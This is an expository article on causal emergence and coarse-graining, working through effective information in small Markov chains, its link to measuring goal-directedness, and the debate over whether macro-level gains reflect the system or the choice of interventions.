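# Coarse-graining, causal emergence and the scale at which goal-directedness is measured

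## What it means to describe a system at a coarser grain

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with a less detailed one, using a fixed rule that treats several fine states or parts as a single coarser one. Physicists do it when they describe a gas by its temperature instead of the speeds of its molecules, and neuroscientists do it when they speak of brain regions instead of neurons. The grain, or scale, of a description is how finely it divides the system. When two descriptions are compared, the finer is the micro level and the coarser is the macro level. These terms are relative, so the micro level need not be fundamental physics. In neuroscience it may be individual synapses, as Comolatti and Hoel (2025) point out in *Consilience in Causation*.

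Whether a system is pursuing a goal may depend on how finely one describes it. At a fine grain, one can describe a household thermostat as a strip of metal that bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact, without mentioning a goal. At a coarser grain, it is a device that keeps the room at 20°C, and it is natural to mention a goal. The goal may exist only at the coarser grain, it may exist at both but be harder to identify at the finer one, or it may be only a convenience for whoever is describing the system.

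According to the theory of causal emergence, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two co-authors introduced in 2013, a macro description of a system can score higher on a measure of causation than the micro description beneath it. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel 2026) illustrates the idea with a thermostat. In principle, the positions of all the particles in the room would predict the thermostat's reading. But the temperature of the room is necessary for a reading of 20°C, while no particular arrangement of particles is, since many others would also produce it.

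The other line of research tries to measure goal-directedness, the extent to which the pursuit of a goal explains or predicts a system's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that an observer may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a mouse that starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the hypothesis that it is after cheese predicts every move, whereas a random guess would be right half the time. If the mouse moves at random, the hypothesis is no better than guessing. The paper's score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures this improvement over chance. This approach doesn't require anything inside the mouse to look like a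 goal, so the score could change if an observer described the mouse's behaviour differently.

### States and transitions

Testing whether such a score changes with grain requires an exact definition of "coarser". The usual setting is a Markov chain. A state is everything a description records about the system at one moment, and a Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state in steps, with probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present one. The transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state.

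A chain has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. From state 4, it always stays in state 4.

| Present state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At this grain the chain looks noisy, because three of its four states leave the next state uncertain. We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into one macro state, A, and let state 4 be macro state B. From state 1, the probability of landing in A is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, and the same is true of states 2 and 3. So in the macro transition matrix, A always leads to A and B always leads to B.

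### When a grouping is consistent

The grouping into A and B is a consistent coarse-graining, meaning that grouping the micro states and then running the macro model gives the same predictions as running the micro model and then grouping the result. In *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) reserve the word "level" for macro descriptions where this holds, at least approximately, and they measure the error by the largest gap between the two results.

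A grouping of a Markov chain's micro states into macro states is strongly lumpable if, within each macro state, every micro state has the same total probability of moving into any given macro state. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, sets out Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the coarse-grained process is itself a Markov chain, whatever the starting probabilities, if and only if the grouping is strongly lumpable.

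Grouping the four states in pairs, {1,2} and {3,4}, does not meet this condition, because the probability of moving into {1,2} is 2/3 from state 3 and zero from state 4. If an observer knows only that the system is in {3,4}, with both states equally likely, the probability that it leaves at the next step is 1/3. If it stays, state 4 becomes the likelier of the two, and the probability of leaving drops to 1/6, then to 1/15 after another stay. The probability of leaving therefore depends on the history of the macro process, which gives information about the hidden micro state, and no single macro transition matrix can reproduce that behaviour.

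Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, treat every partition of a system's states as a separate scale. Four states allow 15 partitions and eight allow 4,140, and Jansma and Hoel expect a randomly chosen one to be "junk", like an average over random bits of different transistors in a computer. In the four-state chain, 6 of the 15 partitions pass the consistency test. Five of these leave state 4 by itself, including the partition that groups nothing. The sixth lumps all four states into one, which is trivially consistent because there is nothing left to predict. Consistency alone is therefore a weak criterion, and Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, uses it as an entry requirement. He starts a random walker on each state in turn, compares the micro and macro predictions over five steps, and discards any macro description for which they differ at all.

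Larger systems can pass the test for a good reason, and Chakraborty's main example is the Ehrenfest urn. Say 100 labelled balls lie in two urns, and at each step one ball, picked at random, moves to the other urn. The micro state lists which urn each ball is in, which makes 2^100 possible states. The macro state is the number of balls in the first urn, which makes 101. If that number is 30, the next ball comes out of the first urn with probability 0.3, no matter which 30 balls are in it. The balls are interchangeable in the dynamics, so the current count is enough to give the probabilities of the next count.

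*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs the instruction c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on the state of particular electrons in the transistors.

A consistent macro model can still leave out something important, such as whether the system is reversible. Chakraborty constructs a different four-state chain in which the system moves from its first state to its second with probability 0.4 but never moves directly back. When the states are grouped in pairs, the chain is consistent and every macro transition has probability 1/2. An observer who saw only the macro states would wrongly conclude that a film of the system looks the same forwards and backwards.

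### Three kinds of grain

Grouping states involves three choices that are easy to confuse: which parts to combine, how long a time step to use, and how finely to divide a variable's values.

Combining parts means treating several components as one, which requires both a choice of components and a rule that turns their joint state into the state of the whole. For example, two switches can each be either 0 or 1. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) describes a rule that maps the settings 00, 10 and 01 to a single macro value, OFF. If states 1, 2 and 3 of the four-state chain are those three settings and state 4 is 11, this rule gives the grouping into A and B. Many other rules are possible. By a formula in *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026), two binary parts allow 14 ways of defining a binary macro unit when observed for one step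 and 65,534 when observed for two.

The second number is so much larger because time can be coarse-grained too. A macro step may consist of several micro steps, and Marshall and colleagues describe a unit whose state depends on eight successive micro updates. Changing the time grain can change what a system appears to do. If a switch flips at every step, an observer who looks only at every second step never sees it change. The four-state chain looks the same at both time grains because its two-step transition matrix is identical to its one-step matrix.

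The grain of values is how many outcomes a variable can take. An observer can record a room's temperature to a tenth of a degree or only as "below 20" and "20 or above". The mouse's choice can be left or right, or one of many exact headings. Using fewer outcomes makes the description coarser even though no parts have merged and no time steps have lengthened. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score, MEG, may differ between a binary variable and a fine-grained one for the same decision or outcome.

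The grain is how finely we describe an agent and its environment. Choosing it is separate from drawing the border between them, which determines, for example, whether a boiler belongs to the thermostat or to its surroundings.

### Measuring information across grains

Comparing descriptions also requires a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In the four-state chain, state 1 leads to three equally likely next states, so the entropy of the next state is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. After state 4 the next state is certain, so its entropy is 0 bits. Entropy also shows how much information coarse-graining can discard. In the long run, the exact arrangement of 100 balls in the Ehrenfest urn has an entropy of 100 bits, while the ball count has only about 4.4 bits by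 Chakraborty's approximation. The other 95.6 bits or so don't help predict the count.

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the four-state chain starts in each of its states with probability 1/4. The next state is then also equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Once the present state is known, the remaining uncertainty is 1.58 bits for three of the states and zero for the fourth, an average of 1.19 bits. The mutual information between the present and next states is the difference, about 0.81 bits.

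This figure alone does not show that the present state causes the next one. To show that, we need the idea of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. The notation, do(x), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how Pearl places intervention one level above association. Suppose a room is warm on half of all days and a thermometer in it reads high on exactly those days. Given a high reading, the probability that the room is warm is 1. If someone forces the needle up by hand, which is do(reading = high), the probability stays at 1/2.

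Intervening on a Markov chain means placing the system in a chosen state and watching the next step. An observer who watches the four-state chain run from state 1 will never see state 4, but do(state = 4) shows that the system stays there. Marshall and colleagues require a micro transition matrix to include everything that matters causally, so that each row is also the response to an intervention. Effective information, the measure on which the theory of causal emergence was first based, is the mutual information between the present state and the next one when interventions set the present state uniformly at random.

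The last tool is the data-processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information about the thing the data concern. If a macro state is a fixed function of the micro state, then successive macro states cannot share more information than successive micro states do. In the four-state chain, again with probability 1/4 for each starting state, successive micro states share 0.81 bits. Grouping the states into A and B keeps all of this information, because the present state reveals only whether the next state will be state 4. Grouping them into {1,2} and {3,4} keeps about 0.08 bits.

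Atay and colleagues give an exact breakdown of the difference between the micro and macro figures. For the grouping in pairs, about 0.23 bits is what the exact micro state would add to a prediction of the next macro state. This part is zero if and only if the grouping is consistent. Another 0.23 bits is what the exact next micro state would add about the macro state before it. The remaining 0.27 bits is micro detail with no bearing on the macro process. None of these parts can be negative, so the macro figure can never exceed the micro one.

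The inequality rules out a coarse description that is more informative than the fine one only when the information in both is calculated from the same probabilities over starting states. If each of the four micro states has probability 1/4, for example, this condition requires A to have probability 3/4 and B to have probability 1/4.

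## How a coarser description can carry more effective information

Effective information (EI) is not bound by the data-processing inequality, because it assigns equal probability to every state of a description, however coarse. In the four-state chain, state 4 has a probability of 1/4 at the micro level. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into the macro state A leaves two states, which raises the probability of state 4 to 1/2. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi built the theory of causal emergence on this feature of EI in their 2013 paper, which is also the first chapter of Hoel's thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016).

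### Scoring one description

Each of the transition matrix's n rows gives the distribution of next states after setting the system to one state. The average of the rows is the distribution when all n settings are equally likely. Each row differs from this average by some number of bits, and EI is the mean difference. In the four-state chain, the average row has 1/4 in every column. The row for state 4 differs from it by log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because setting the system to state 4 makes certain a next state that has probability 1/4 in the average row. Setting the system to any other state only rules out state 4 as the next state, so the other three rows each differ by log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. The mean of the four differences is 0.81 bits, the mutual information calculated earlier.

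The same number comes from a formula that separates the reasons for a low score:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Determinism is 1 minus the ratio of the rows' average entropy to log₂ n. It is 1 if every state has a single successor and 0 if every state leads to all n states with equal probability, so noise lowers it. Degeneracy is 1 minus the ratio of the average row's entropy to log₂ n. It is 0 if the next states are spread evenly and 1 if every state leads to the same successor. A high degeneracy means that different causes converge on the same effects, so an observer cannot tell from the effect which cause produced it. In the four-state chain, the rows have an average entropy of 1.19 bits, which gives a determinism of 0.406. The average row has the maximum entropy of 2 bits, so degeneracy is 0, and EI is 0.406 × 2 ≈ 0.81 bits.

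Hoel calls the difference between the two terms effectiveness. The factor log₂ n makes EI larger for systems with more states. Hoel (2017), in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, compares a two-position light switch with a dial that has 256 settings, each controlling its own bulb perfectly. Both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has an EI of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits. A macro description always has fewer states than the micro one, so its log₂ n is always smaller. It can have a higher EI only if its effectiveness rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls.

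### Scoring every coarse-graining

Scoring a macro description also requires a rule for setting a macro state. In the 2013 paper, this means setting each of its micro states equally often and averaging the effects. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still uses this rule, with uniform probabilities over the macro states and within each one. For the grouping into A and B, each macro state gets probability 1/2, so states 1, 2 and 3 get 1/6 each and state 4 gets 1/2.

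| Description | States | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 4 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 3 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

In the second row of the table, the macro state {1,2} and state 3 each lead to {1,2} with probability 2/3 and to state 3 with probability 1/3. This description is less noisy than the micro one because it no longer distinguishes state 1 from state 2. It is also slightly degenerate, because {1,2} is now a likelier successor than the others. The third row removes the remaining noise.

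The theory repeats this calculation for each coarse-graining and selects the one with the highest EI. Causal emergence is the difference between that maximum and the EI of the micro description, here 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. Of the chain's 15 partitions, the grouping into A and B has the highest EI, followed by the three that merge two of the states 1, 2 and 3, and then the micro description. The other ten all have an EI below 0.1 bits.

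States 1, 2 and 3 have identical rows, so the only fact about the present that affects the future is whether the system is in state 4. The top five descriptions all preserve this yes-or-no fact, and their EI is its entropy, which is highest when the two answers are equally likely. Merging two of the first three states raises the probability of "yes" from 1/4 to 1/3, and merging all three raises it to 1/2, so the entropy rises from 0.81 to 0.92 to 1 bit.

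Adding interchangeable micro states lowers micro EI without affecting macro EI. With seven states like 1, 2 and 3 and one that stays put, micro EI is about 0.54 bits. With 99 such states, it is about 0.08 bits, and it tends to zero as the number grows, while the EI of the two-state macro description stays at 1 bit.

Coarse-graining can raise EI even when a system has no noise. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* gives a second four-state chain, in which states 1, 2 and 3 always lead to state 1 and state 4 always leads to itself. Determinism is 1, but degeneracy is 0.594 because three causes share one effect. Micro EI is again 0.81 bits, and grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into one state again raises EI to 1 bit.

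### When coarse-graining lowers the score

In a chain that runs in a loop, state 1 leads to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 back to 1. Every state has one successor, which no other state shares, so determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0, and EI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Grouping the states as {1,4} and {2,3} gives a consistent macro model in which the system alternates between the two groups. That model is also perfectly deterministic, but it has only two states, so its EI is 1 bit. Grouping them as {1,2} and {3,4} reduces EI to 0, because from either group the system is equally likely to stay or leave.

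No coarse-graining of such a system can increase its EI. Its effectiveness is already 1, so its EI is the maximum for its number of states, and a macro description with fewer states has a lower maximum. The 2013 paper generalizes this to show that if the micro EI exceeds log₂ m, no macro description with m states can have a higher EI.

This could limit the theory's scope, because the fundamental laws of physics may be of this kind, with every state having a unique past and future. Hoel treats that as an open question. He replies that no real system is completely isolated, so noise gets in from outside, and that scientists usually work with a micro level well above fundamental physics. His reply defends using EI to choose among models of a cell or a brain, but it does not establish that macro descriptions carry more effective information than the most detailed physical description possible.

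### Macro states as an error-correcting code

Hoel's explanation for the gain comes from communication theory. A noisy channel turns each input into an output with certain probabilities, which form a table like a transition matrix. How much information gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the highest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, and he proved that suitable codes can send information with almost no errors at any rate below it. An error-correcting code uses only some of the possible messages, so that noise is unlikely to turn one of them into another.

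Hoel treats the four-state chain as a channel whose input is the state someone sets and whose output is the next state. Suppose a sender transmits the twelve digits 001011010011. With the micro code, each state stands for two digits, so the message takes six uses of the channel. But states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to any of those three states with equal probability. Four of the six pairs rely on these states, and each has only a 1/3 chance of arriving intact, so the whole message has a 1 in 81 chance. With the macro code, states 1, 2 and 3 all mean 0 and state 4 means 1. The 2016 preprint of *When the map is better than the territory* points out that the message then takes twelve uses instead of six but arrives without error. With the micro code, the sender attempts 2 bits per use and loses 1.19. With the macro code, the sender attempts 1 bit per use, which is the channel's capacity, and loses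 none.

In the channel analogy, the extra information comes from grouping states, which changes how often each micro state serves as an input. The channel stays the same, and a sender with only the micro transition matrix could also reach 1 bit by using state 4 half of the time. Critics have therefore objected that the gain depends on EI's uniform probabilities.

Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any choice of description can give. It can't exceed the channel capacity and may fall short of it, because a description allows only certain input probabilities. One of his examples has eight states, of which six lead to all eight with equal probability and two always lead back to themselves. Micro EI is 0.63 bits. Leaving the six random states out of the model, which also counts as a macro description in his theory, raises EI to 1 bit. Grouping them into one macro state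 instead raises it to 1.21 bits, just below the channel capacity of 1.25 bits.

Removing noise does not always increase EI. Suppose states 1 and 2 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 3 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 in the same way. Grouping the states in pairs removes all the noise and doubles effectiveness from 0.5 to 1, but EI stays at 1 bit because log₂ n halves. The uniform distribution over micro states already reaches the channel's capacity. This is always true when the rows of the matrix are rearrangements of one another and the columns are too, so a gain in EI requires some asymmetry, such as the original chain's split into three states and one.

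### Larger systems and the search for the maximum

The 2013 paper applies the procedure to small networks of logic gates. One network has four noisy AND gates, each of which tends to switch on only if both of its inputs are on. It has 16 micro states and an EI of 1.15 bits. The best macro description pairs the gates into two elements, each on only if both of its gates are on, and has an EI of 1.55 bits. Having fewer states lowers EI by 0.57 bits, but higher effectiveness raises it by 0.97 bits. Most of the improvement comes from reduced noise. Another network has six AND gates with no noise but considerable convergence, and grouping them into three elements raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

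Coarse-graining time can also increase EI. In another example, two elements respond to a burst of two spikes by producing a burst of two spikes. Over a single time step, an observer sees only half of each burst, and EI is 0.16 bits. Over two steps, it is 1.38 bits. If the observer also treats every pattern other than two spikes as "off", EI reaches 2 bits, the maximum for two binary elements. The largest gain in the paper comes from combining both kinds of grouping. For nine neuron-like units, arranged in three groups and observed two time steps at a time, EI rises from 0.59 to 3.51 bits.

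These searches do not allow every partition. For two gates, grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 is ruled out, because the macro state would then show the state of the first gate alone. The stated reason is that access to such details could let a macro level make up for having fewer states.

Even with this restriction, the search soon becomes impractical, because sixteen states have more than ten billion partitions. The 2013 paper acknowledges that nobody can measure EI at every grain of a real biological system. Researchers have therefore turned to machine learning. Yuan and colleagues describe the Neural Information Squeezer, a neural network that uses data to learn a set of macro variables and the rules by which they change. Its successor, NIS+, maximises EI directly, and its developers tested it on simulated data and recordings of human brain activity. A trained network returns the best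 macro description it has found, which may not be the best possible one.

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi argued in 2013 that causation occurs only at the level where effective information (EI) peaks, because treating both the micro and macro levels as causal would count the same causes twice. On this view, when EI peaks at a macro level, that level replaces the micro level as the place where causation happens. Hoel's revised theory of 2025 instead spreads causal contributions over many scales.

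### Whether other measures agree

A macro description might score higher than a micro one only because of some peculiarity of EI. In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) tested this by collecting over a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. These measures include a formal version of David Hume's idea that causes and effects regularly occur together, the probability-raising measures of the philosophers Ellery Eells and Patrick Suppes, the psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure of causal power, several based on David Lewis's account of what would have happened without the cause, and three by Judea Pearl.

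Most of these measures combine a cause's sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability that the effect follows the cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs when something else happens instead. Eells's measure, for example, is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. In the four-state chain, state 1 leads back to itself with probability 1/3. If one of the other three states, chosen at random, occurs instead, the probability of state 1 is 2/9, so Eells's measure is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9. For the macro transition from A to A, sufficiency and necessity are both 1, so the measure rises to 1. Determinism and degeneracy are the counterparts of sufficiency and necessity in information theory. Jansma and Hoel call 1 minus degeneracy "specificity", so that higher values are better for both terms.

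Comolatti and Hoel tested the measures on a Markov chain with 16 states in two groups of eight, in which the system always jumps from one group to the other. They varied how noisy the jumps were and how often they converged on the same targets. The macro description has only two states, ON and OFF, and always alternates between them, so by construction it has no noise or convergence, however much the micro level has. They repeated the test with groups of unequal size and with three ways of assigning probabilities to interventions: uniformly, by how often the system visits each state in the long run, or only over states similar to the current one.

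All the measures showed causal emergence under some conditions. The gains were largest when the micro level was noisy or its transitions converged, and they were larger for weak transitions than for dominant ones. When the micro level was close to deterministic and had little convergence, the micro description usually scored higher. EI was the most conservative measure. With two equal groups and uniform interventions, the 16 equally likely micro states make ON and OFF equally likely, so by the data-processing inequality coarse-graining cannot raise the system-wide EI. When states are weighted by their long-run frequencies, EI is the mutual information between successive states, and its average also showed no gain.

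*Consilience in Causation*, the published version of the study, adds networks of noisy NAND gates, which switch off only if all their inputs are on. Most measures again showed gains, either on average or for particular transitions. The paper also reports odd results for two measures. One, based on the effect of flipping a single bit of the state, showed emergence in every condition, and the other, one of Lewis's measures, averaged to zero.

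The comparison shows that measures other than EI can also favour a macro description. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because the measures share ingredients and, under the conditions of the test, Pearl's three are identical to those of Eells, Lewis and Cheng. A measure that increases with sufficiency and necessity will tend to favour a macro model whose causes are fully sufficient and necessary over a noisy micro model. The study also compared the micro level with only one macro description, chosen in advance, so it does not show that different measures would agree on the best scale in a search across scales.

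Varley and Hoel (2021), in *Emergence as the conversion of information*, tried to explain the gain without relying on EI. They divided the ordinary mutual information between a network's past and future, which can't increase under coarse-graining, into types. Information is redundant if several parts of the network each carry it, and synergistic if it is available only from the parts taken together. For instance, if a gate outputs 1 exactly when its two random inputs differ, neither input alone gives any information about the output, but the pair determines it. In some networks, coarse-graining left the total unchanged but shifted it from redundant towards synergistic information. The size of such a shift depends on the definition of redundancy, which has several competing formulas and no accepted standard.

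### Applications to real data

*Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, describes the largest application so far, in which Brennan Klein and colleagues analysed protein interaction networks from more than 1,800 species, with over eight million interactions in total. They used a version of EI that measures how certain the connections in a network are. *Consilience in Causation* cites this work as some evidence that evolution favours causal emergence, possibly because networks with informative macro scales cope better when some of their parts fail. It also reports that causal emergence is more common in biological networks than in technological ones.

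These results are less directly about causation than the logic-gate examples. A map of protein interactions records which proteins bind to each other, and the network version of EI treats those links as routes for a random walker moving between proteins. Nobody set each protein to each of its states and recorded what followed. Varley and Hoel describe measures based on random walkers as "not directly causal", though they think these measures capture aspects of causation.

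## Whether the gain belongs to the system or to the choice of interventions

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 of the four-state chain into A raises EI by 0.19 bits. The system stays the same, but the macro calculation sets it to state 4 twice as often as the micro calculation does. Critics of causal emergence argue that this change in interventions produces the gain. If they are right, a peak in EI at some scale reflects the choice of interventions and is poor evidence that causation happens at that scale.

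### The charge of a normalization trick

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the argument with an eight-state system in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, a blog post from June 2017. States 1 to 7 always lead to state 1, and state 8 always leads to itself. If all eight states are equally likely, the present state gives about 0.54 bits of information about the next one. If the first seven states are grouped into one macro state, A, and the two macro states are equally likely, the present macro state gives 1 bit about the next. But this calculation gives A a probability of 1/2, while equal probabilities for the eight micro states would give it 7/8. Aaronson wants the macro probabilities to follow from the micro ones. The macro description can then never give more information than the micro one, because the micro state determines the macro state.

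Aaronson accepts that macro causes exist but denies that they are a problem for reductionism. He writes that he scratched his nose because it itched, and that physics still governs the particles in his nose. Hoel agrees that the micro level determines everything above it, so the two disagree mainly about whether EI compares the levels fairly.

In the four-state chain, the micro description carries as much information as the macro one if the experimenter sets the micro states with the probabilities that the macro interventions imply, which are 1/6 each for states 1, 2 and 3 and 1/2 for state 4. The next state then has the same distribution as the present one, with an entropy of 3 × 1/6 × log₂ 6 + 1/2 × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.79 bits. Half of the time the present state is 1, 2 or 3, which leaves log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty about the next state. State 4 leaves none, so the average uncertainty is 1/2 × log₂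 3 ≈ 0.79 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, the same as for the macro description.

| Probabilities of states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Micro description | Grouping into A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The theory of causal emergence compares the micro figure in the first row with the macro figure in the second. Within a row, the macro figure can never exceed the micro figure, because of the data-processing inequality. Here the two are equal in each row because states 1, 2 and 3 have identical transition probabilities, so grouping them loses no information.

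Any gain in EI therefore equals the change in the micro description's information when the experimenter switches from uniform interventions to those the macro description implies, minus the information that grouping loses under the new interventions. In the four-state chain, the switch adds 0.19 bits and grouping loses none. If all the groups are the same size, the interventions don't change, and because grouping never adds information, EI cannot rise.

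The network of four noisy AND gates behaves in the same way. Each gate always switches on if both its inputs are on, and otherwise switches on with probability 0.3. With all 16 micro states equally likely, the micro and macro descriptions both carry 1.15 bits. If each pair instead has both gates on half the time and splits the other half equally among its three remaining states, both descriptions carry 1.55 bits. The apparent gain of 0.40 bits comes entirely from the change of interventions.

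### Interventions defined at their own level

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) replies that an intervention on a macro variable should be defined at the macro level. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, we flip it up and down equally often. Under Aaronson's rule, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of microscopic arrangements that realize each, so the strength of the connection would depend on those numbers. Similarly, a randomized trial of a cancer treatment assigns patients to treatments, and nobody expects this to amount to randomizing the microscopic states of their bodies.

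Hoel adds that the rule makes no sense for macro descriptions that leave something out. Suppose a system has elements A, B, C and D, and the macro model omits D. Using the same interventions for both models would mean omitting D from the micro model too, so it would no longer be the micro model. In his view, we must either let each level have its own interventions or give up comparing levels.

The light switch argument is a good one. In the version of the chain with 99 interchangeable states and one that always leads to itself, Aaronson's rule gives the macro description only 0.08 bits, which is strangely low given that A always leads to A and B always leads to B. But Hoel's micro-level EI has the same problem, because it also falls towards zero as interchangeable states are added. If the number of micro states shouldn't affect the strength of a macro connection, it is hard to see why adding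 more should make the micro level causally weak.

In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, Hoel also suggested that nature might supply inputs that are uniform at some macro scale. Aaronson answers that unknown influences could equally produce many other distributions. Even if nature did supply uniform macro inputs, the second row of the table would apply, and the micro description would also carry 1 bit.

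Hoel concedes that nobody has proved that EI is the best or only measure of causation, and he considers this a better criticism than Aaronson's. Aaronson had already read a five-page reply from Hoel in 2017 and stood by his own post.

### Gains under other distributions

Another reply is that causal emergence doesn't depend on uniform interventions. Comolatti and Hoel tested their measures with three distributions of interventions, none of which they consider perfect. Uniform interventions can include far-fetched possibilities. If a plant dies because your friend forgot to water it, and you count every possible waterer equally, the Queen of England caused its death as much as your friend did. Long-run frequencies leave out whatever the system never does, and they would make a switch's power over a bulb depend on how often the people in the house use it. Comolatti and Hoel prefer local interventions,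 which include only states similar to the current one.

Comolatti and Hoel found gains under all three, except in system-wide EI under long-run frequencies. This exception is the case that matters for Aaronson's objection, because the long-run frequency of a macro state is the sum of the frequencies of its micro states, so the probabilities at the two levels are automatically compatible, as he demands.

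Under long-run frequencies, some individual transitions still showed gains in effect information, a logarithmic measure of how much a cause raises the probability of its effect. But with compatible probabilities, a macro transition can't score higher than the weighted average of the micro transitions it replaces, so it can only score higher than the weaker ones.

Measures that combine sufficiency and necessity are not bound in this way. In the four-state chain, with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 used for both descriptions, state 1 is sufficient for the next state to be in A. But if the system is in one of the other states, the next state is still in A with probability 2/5, because states 2 and 3 also lead to A. Eells's measure is therefore 3/5 for state 1 and 1 for A itself. This gain remains even when the probabilities are compatible, as Aaronson demands. This is a numerical version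 of the thermostat example, with A as the room's temperature and state 1 as one arrangement of the particles.

Whether the gain belongs to the system depends on the quantity being measured. Grouping states can't increase the total information that a system's present carries about its future, once both levels use the same probabilities, but it can identify a cause that is more nearly necessary for a given effect. It can do this because states 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, which is a property of the transition matrix and doesn't depend on the choice of interventions.

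*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) replaces EI with a score computed directly from the singular values of the transition matrix. Each singular value measures how strongly the matrix responds to one independent kind of difference among present states, and a value of zero means that this difference has no effect on the next state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes emergence under this measure as the increase in the average singular value after the negligible ones are discarded. The four-state chain has singular values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so discarding the zeros raises the average from 0.5 to 1, an increase of 0.5.

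A chain made of two pairs of interchangeable states has the same singular values and the same score, although grouping the pairs doesn't change its EI. The new measure therefore detects interchangeable states even when the groups are equal in size. The score still depends on the number of micro states, and rises from 0.5 to 0.98 in the chain with 99 interchangeable states.

### Macro interventions with ambiguous effects

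In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raise two objections to how the theory builds its macro models. The first is that some macro interventions are ambiguous. In their example, total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which can have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising total cholesterol by a certain amount depends on which kind is raised. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it.

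Maximizing EI can select a grouping with this defect. In the chain without noise, states 1, 2 and 3 always lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. If state 3 instead leads to state 4 a quarter of the time, micro EI is 0.69 bits, and the partition into {1,2,3} and {4} again has the highest EI of the 15 partitions, at 0.79 bits. But the effect of do(A) now depends on which of the three states it sets. The probability of B at the next step is 0 from state 1 or 2 and 1/4 from state 3. Hoel's rule averages over the three states and gives 1/12, which is not the probability for any of them.

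Eberhardt and Lee consider this averaging arbitrary. In a published report, one of the paper's referees explains why it is worse than ordinary averaging. A drug trial harmlessly averages over patients who respond differently, but here the average is over different versions of the cause. Knowing which version was used improves the forecast, so the macro variable doesn't fully describe the intervention.

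Another referee partly defended Hoel, arguing that if LDL and HDL have opposite effects, combining them produces a weak cause, which a search for the highest EI should reject. This argument holds when the effects cancel out, but not in the modified chain, where the three states behave similarly enough that grouping them gives a higher EI.

Differences between grouped states are not always a problem. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* gives an example with eight states, in which the first seven all have different transition probabilities but never lead to the eighth. Grouping the seven raises EI from 0.81 to 1 bit. Someone can set the macro state by choosing any of the seven, and the next macro state will be the same. The choice matters only if it changes the effect at the macro level.

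### Grouping states and skipping steps

Eberhardt and Lee's second objection is that abstraction and marginalization give different results depending on which is done first. Abstraction groups states, while marginalization removes a variable and keeps the relationship between the others. Here, marginalization removes an intermediate time step and keeps the link between the first and last states. If a macro model is sound, the order shouldn't matter.

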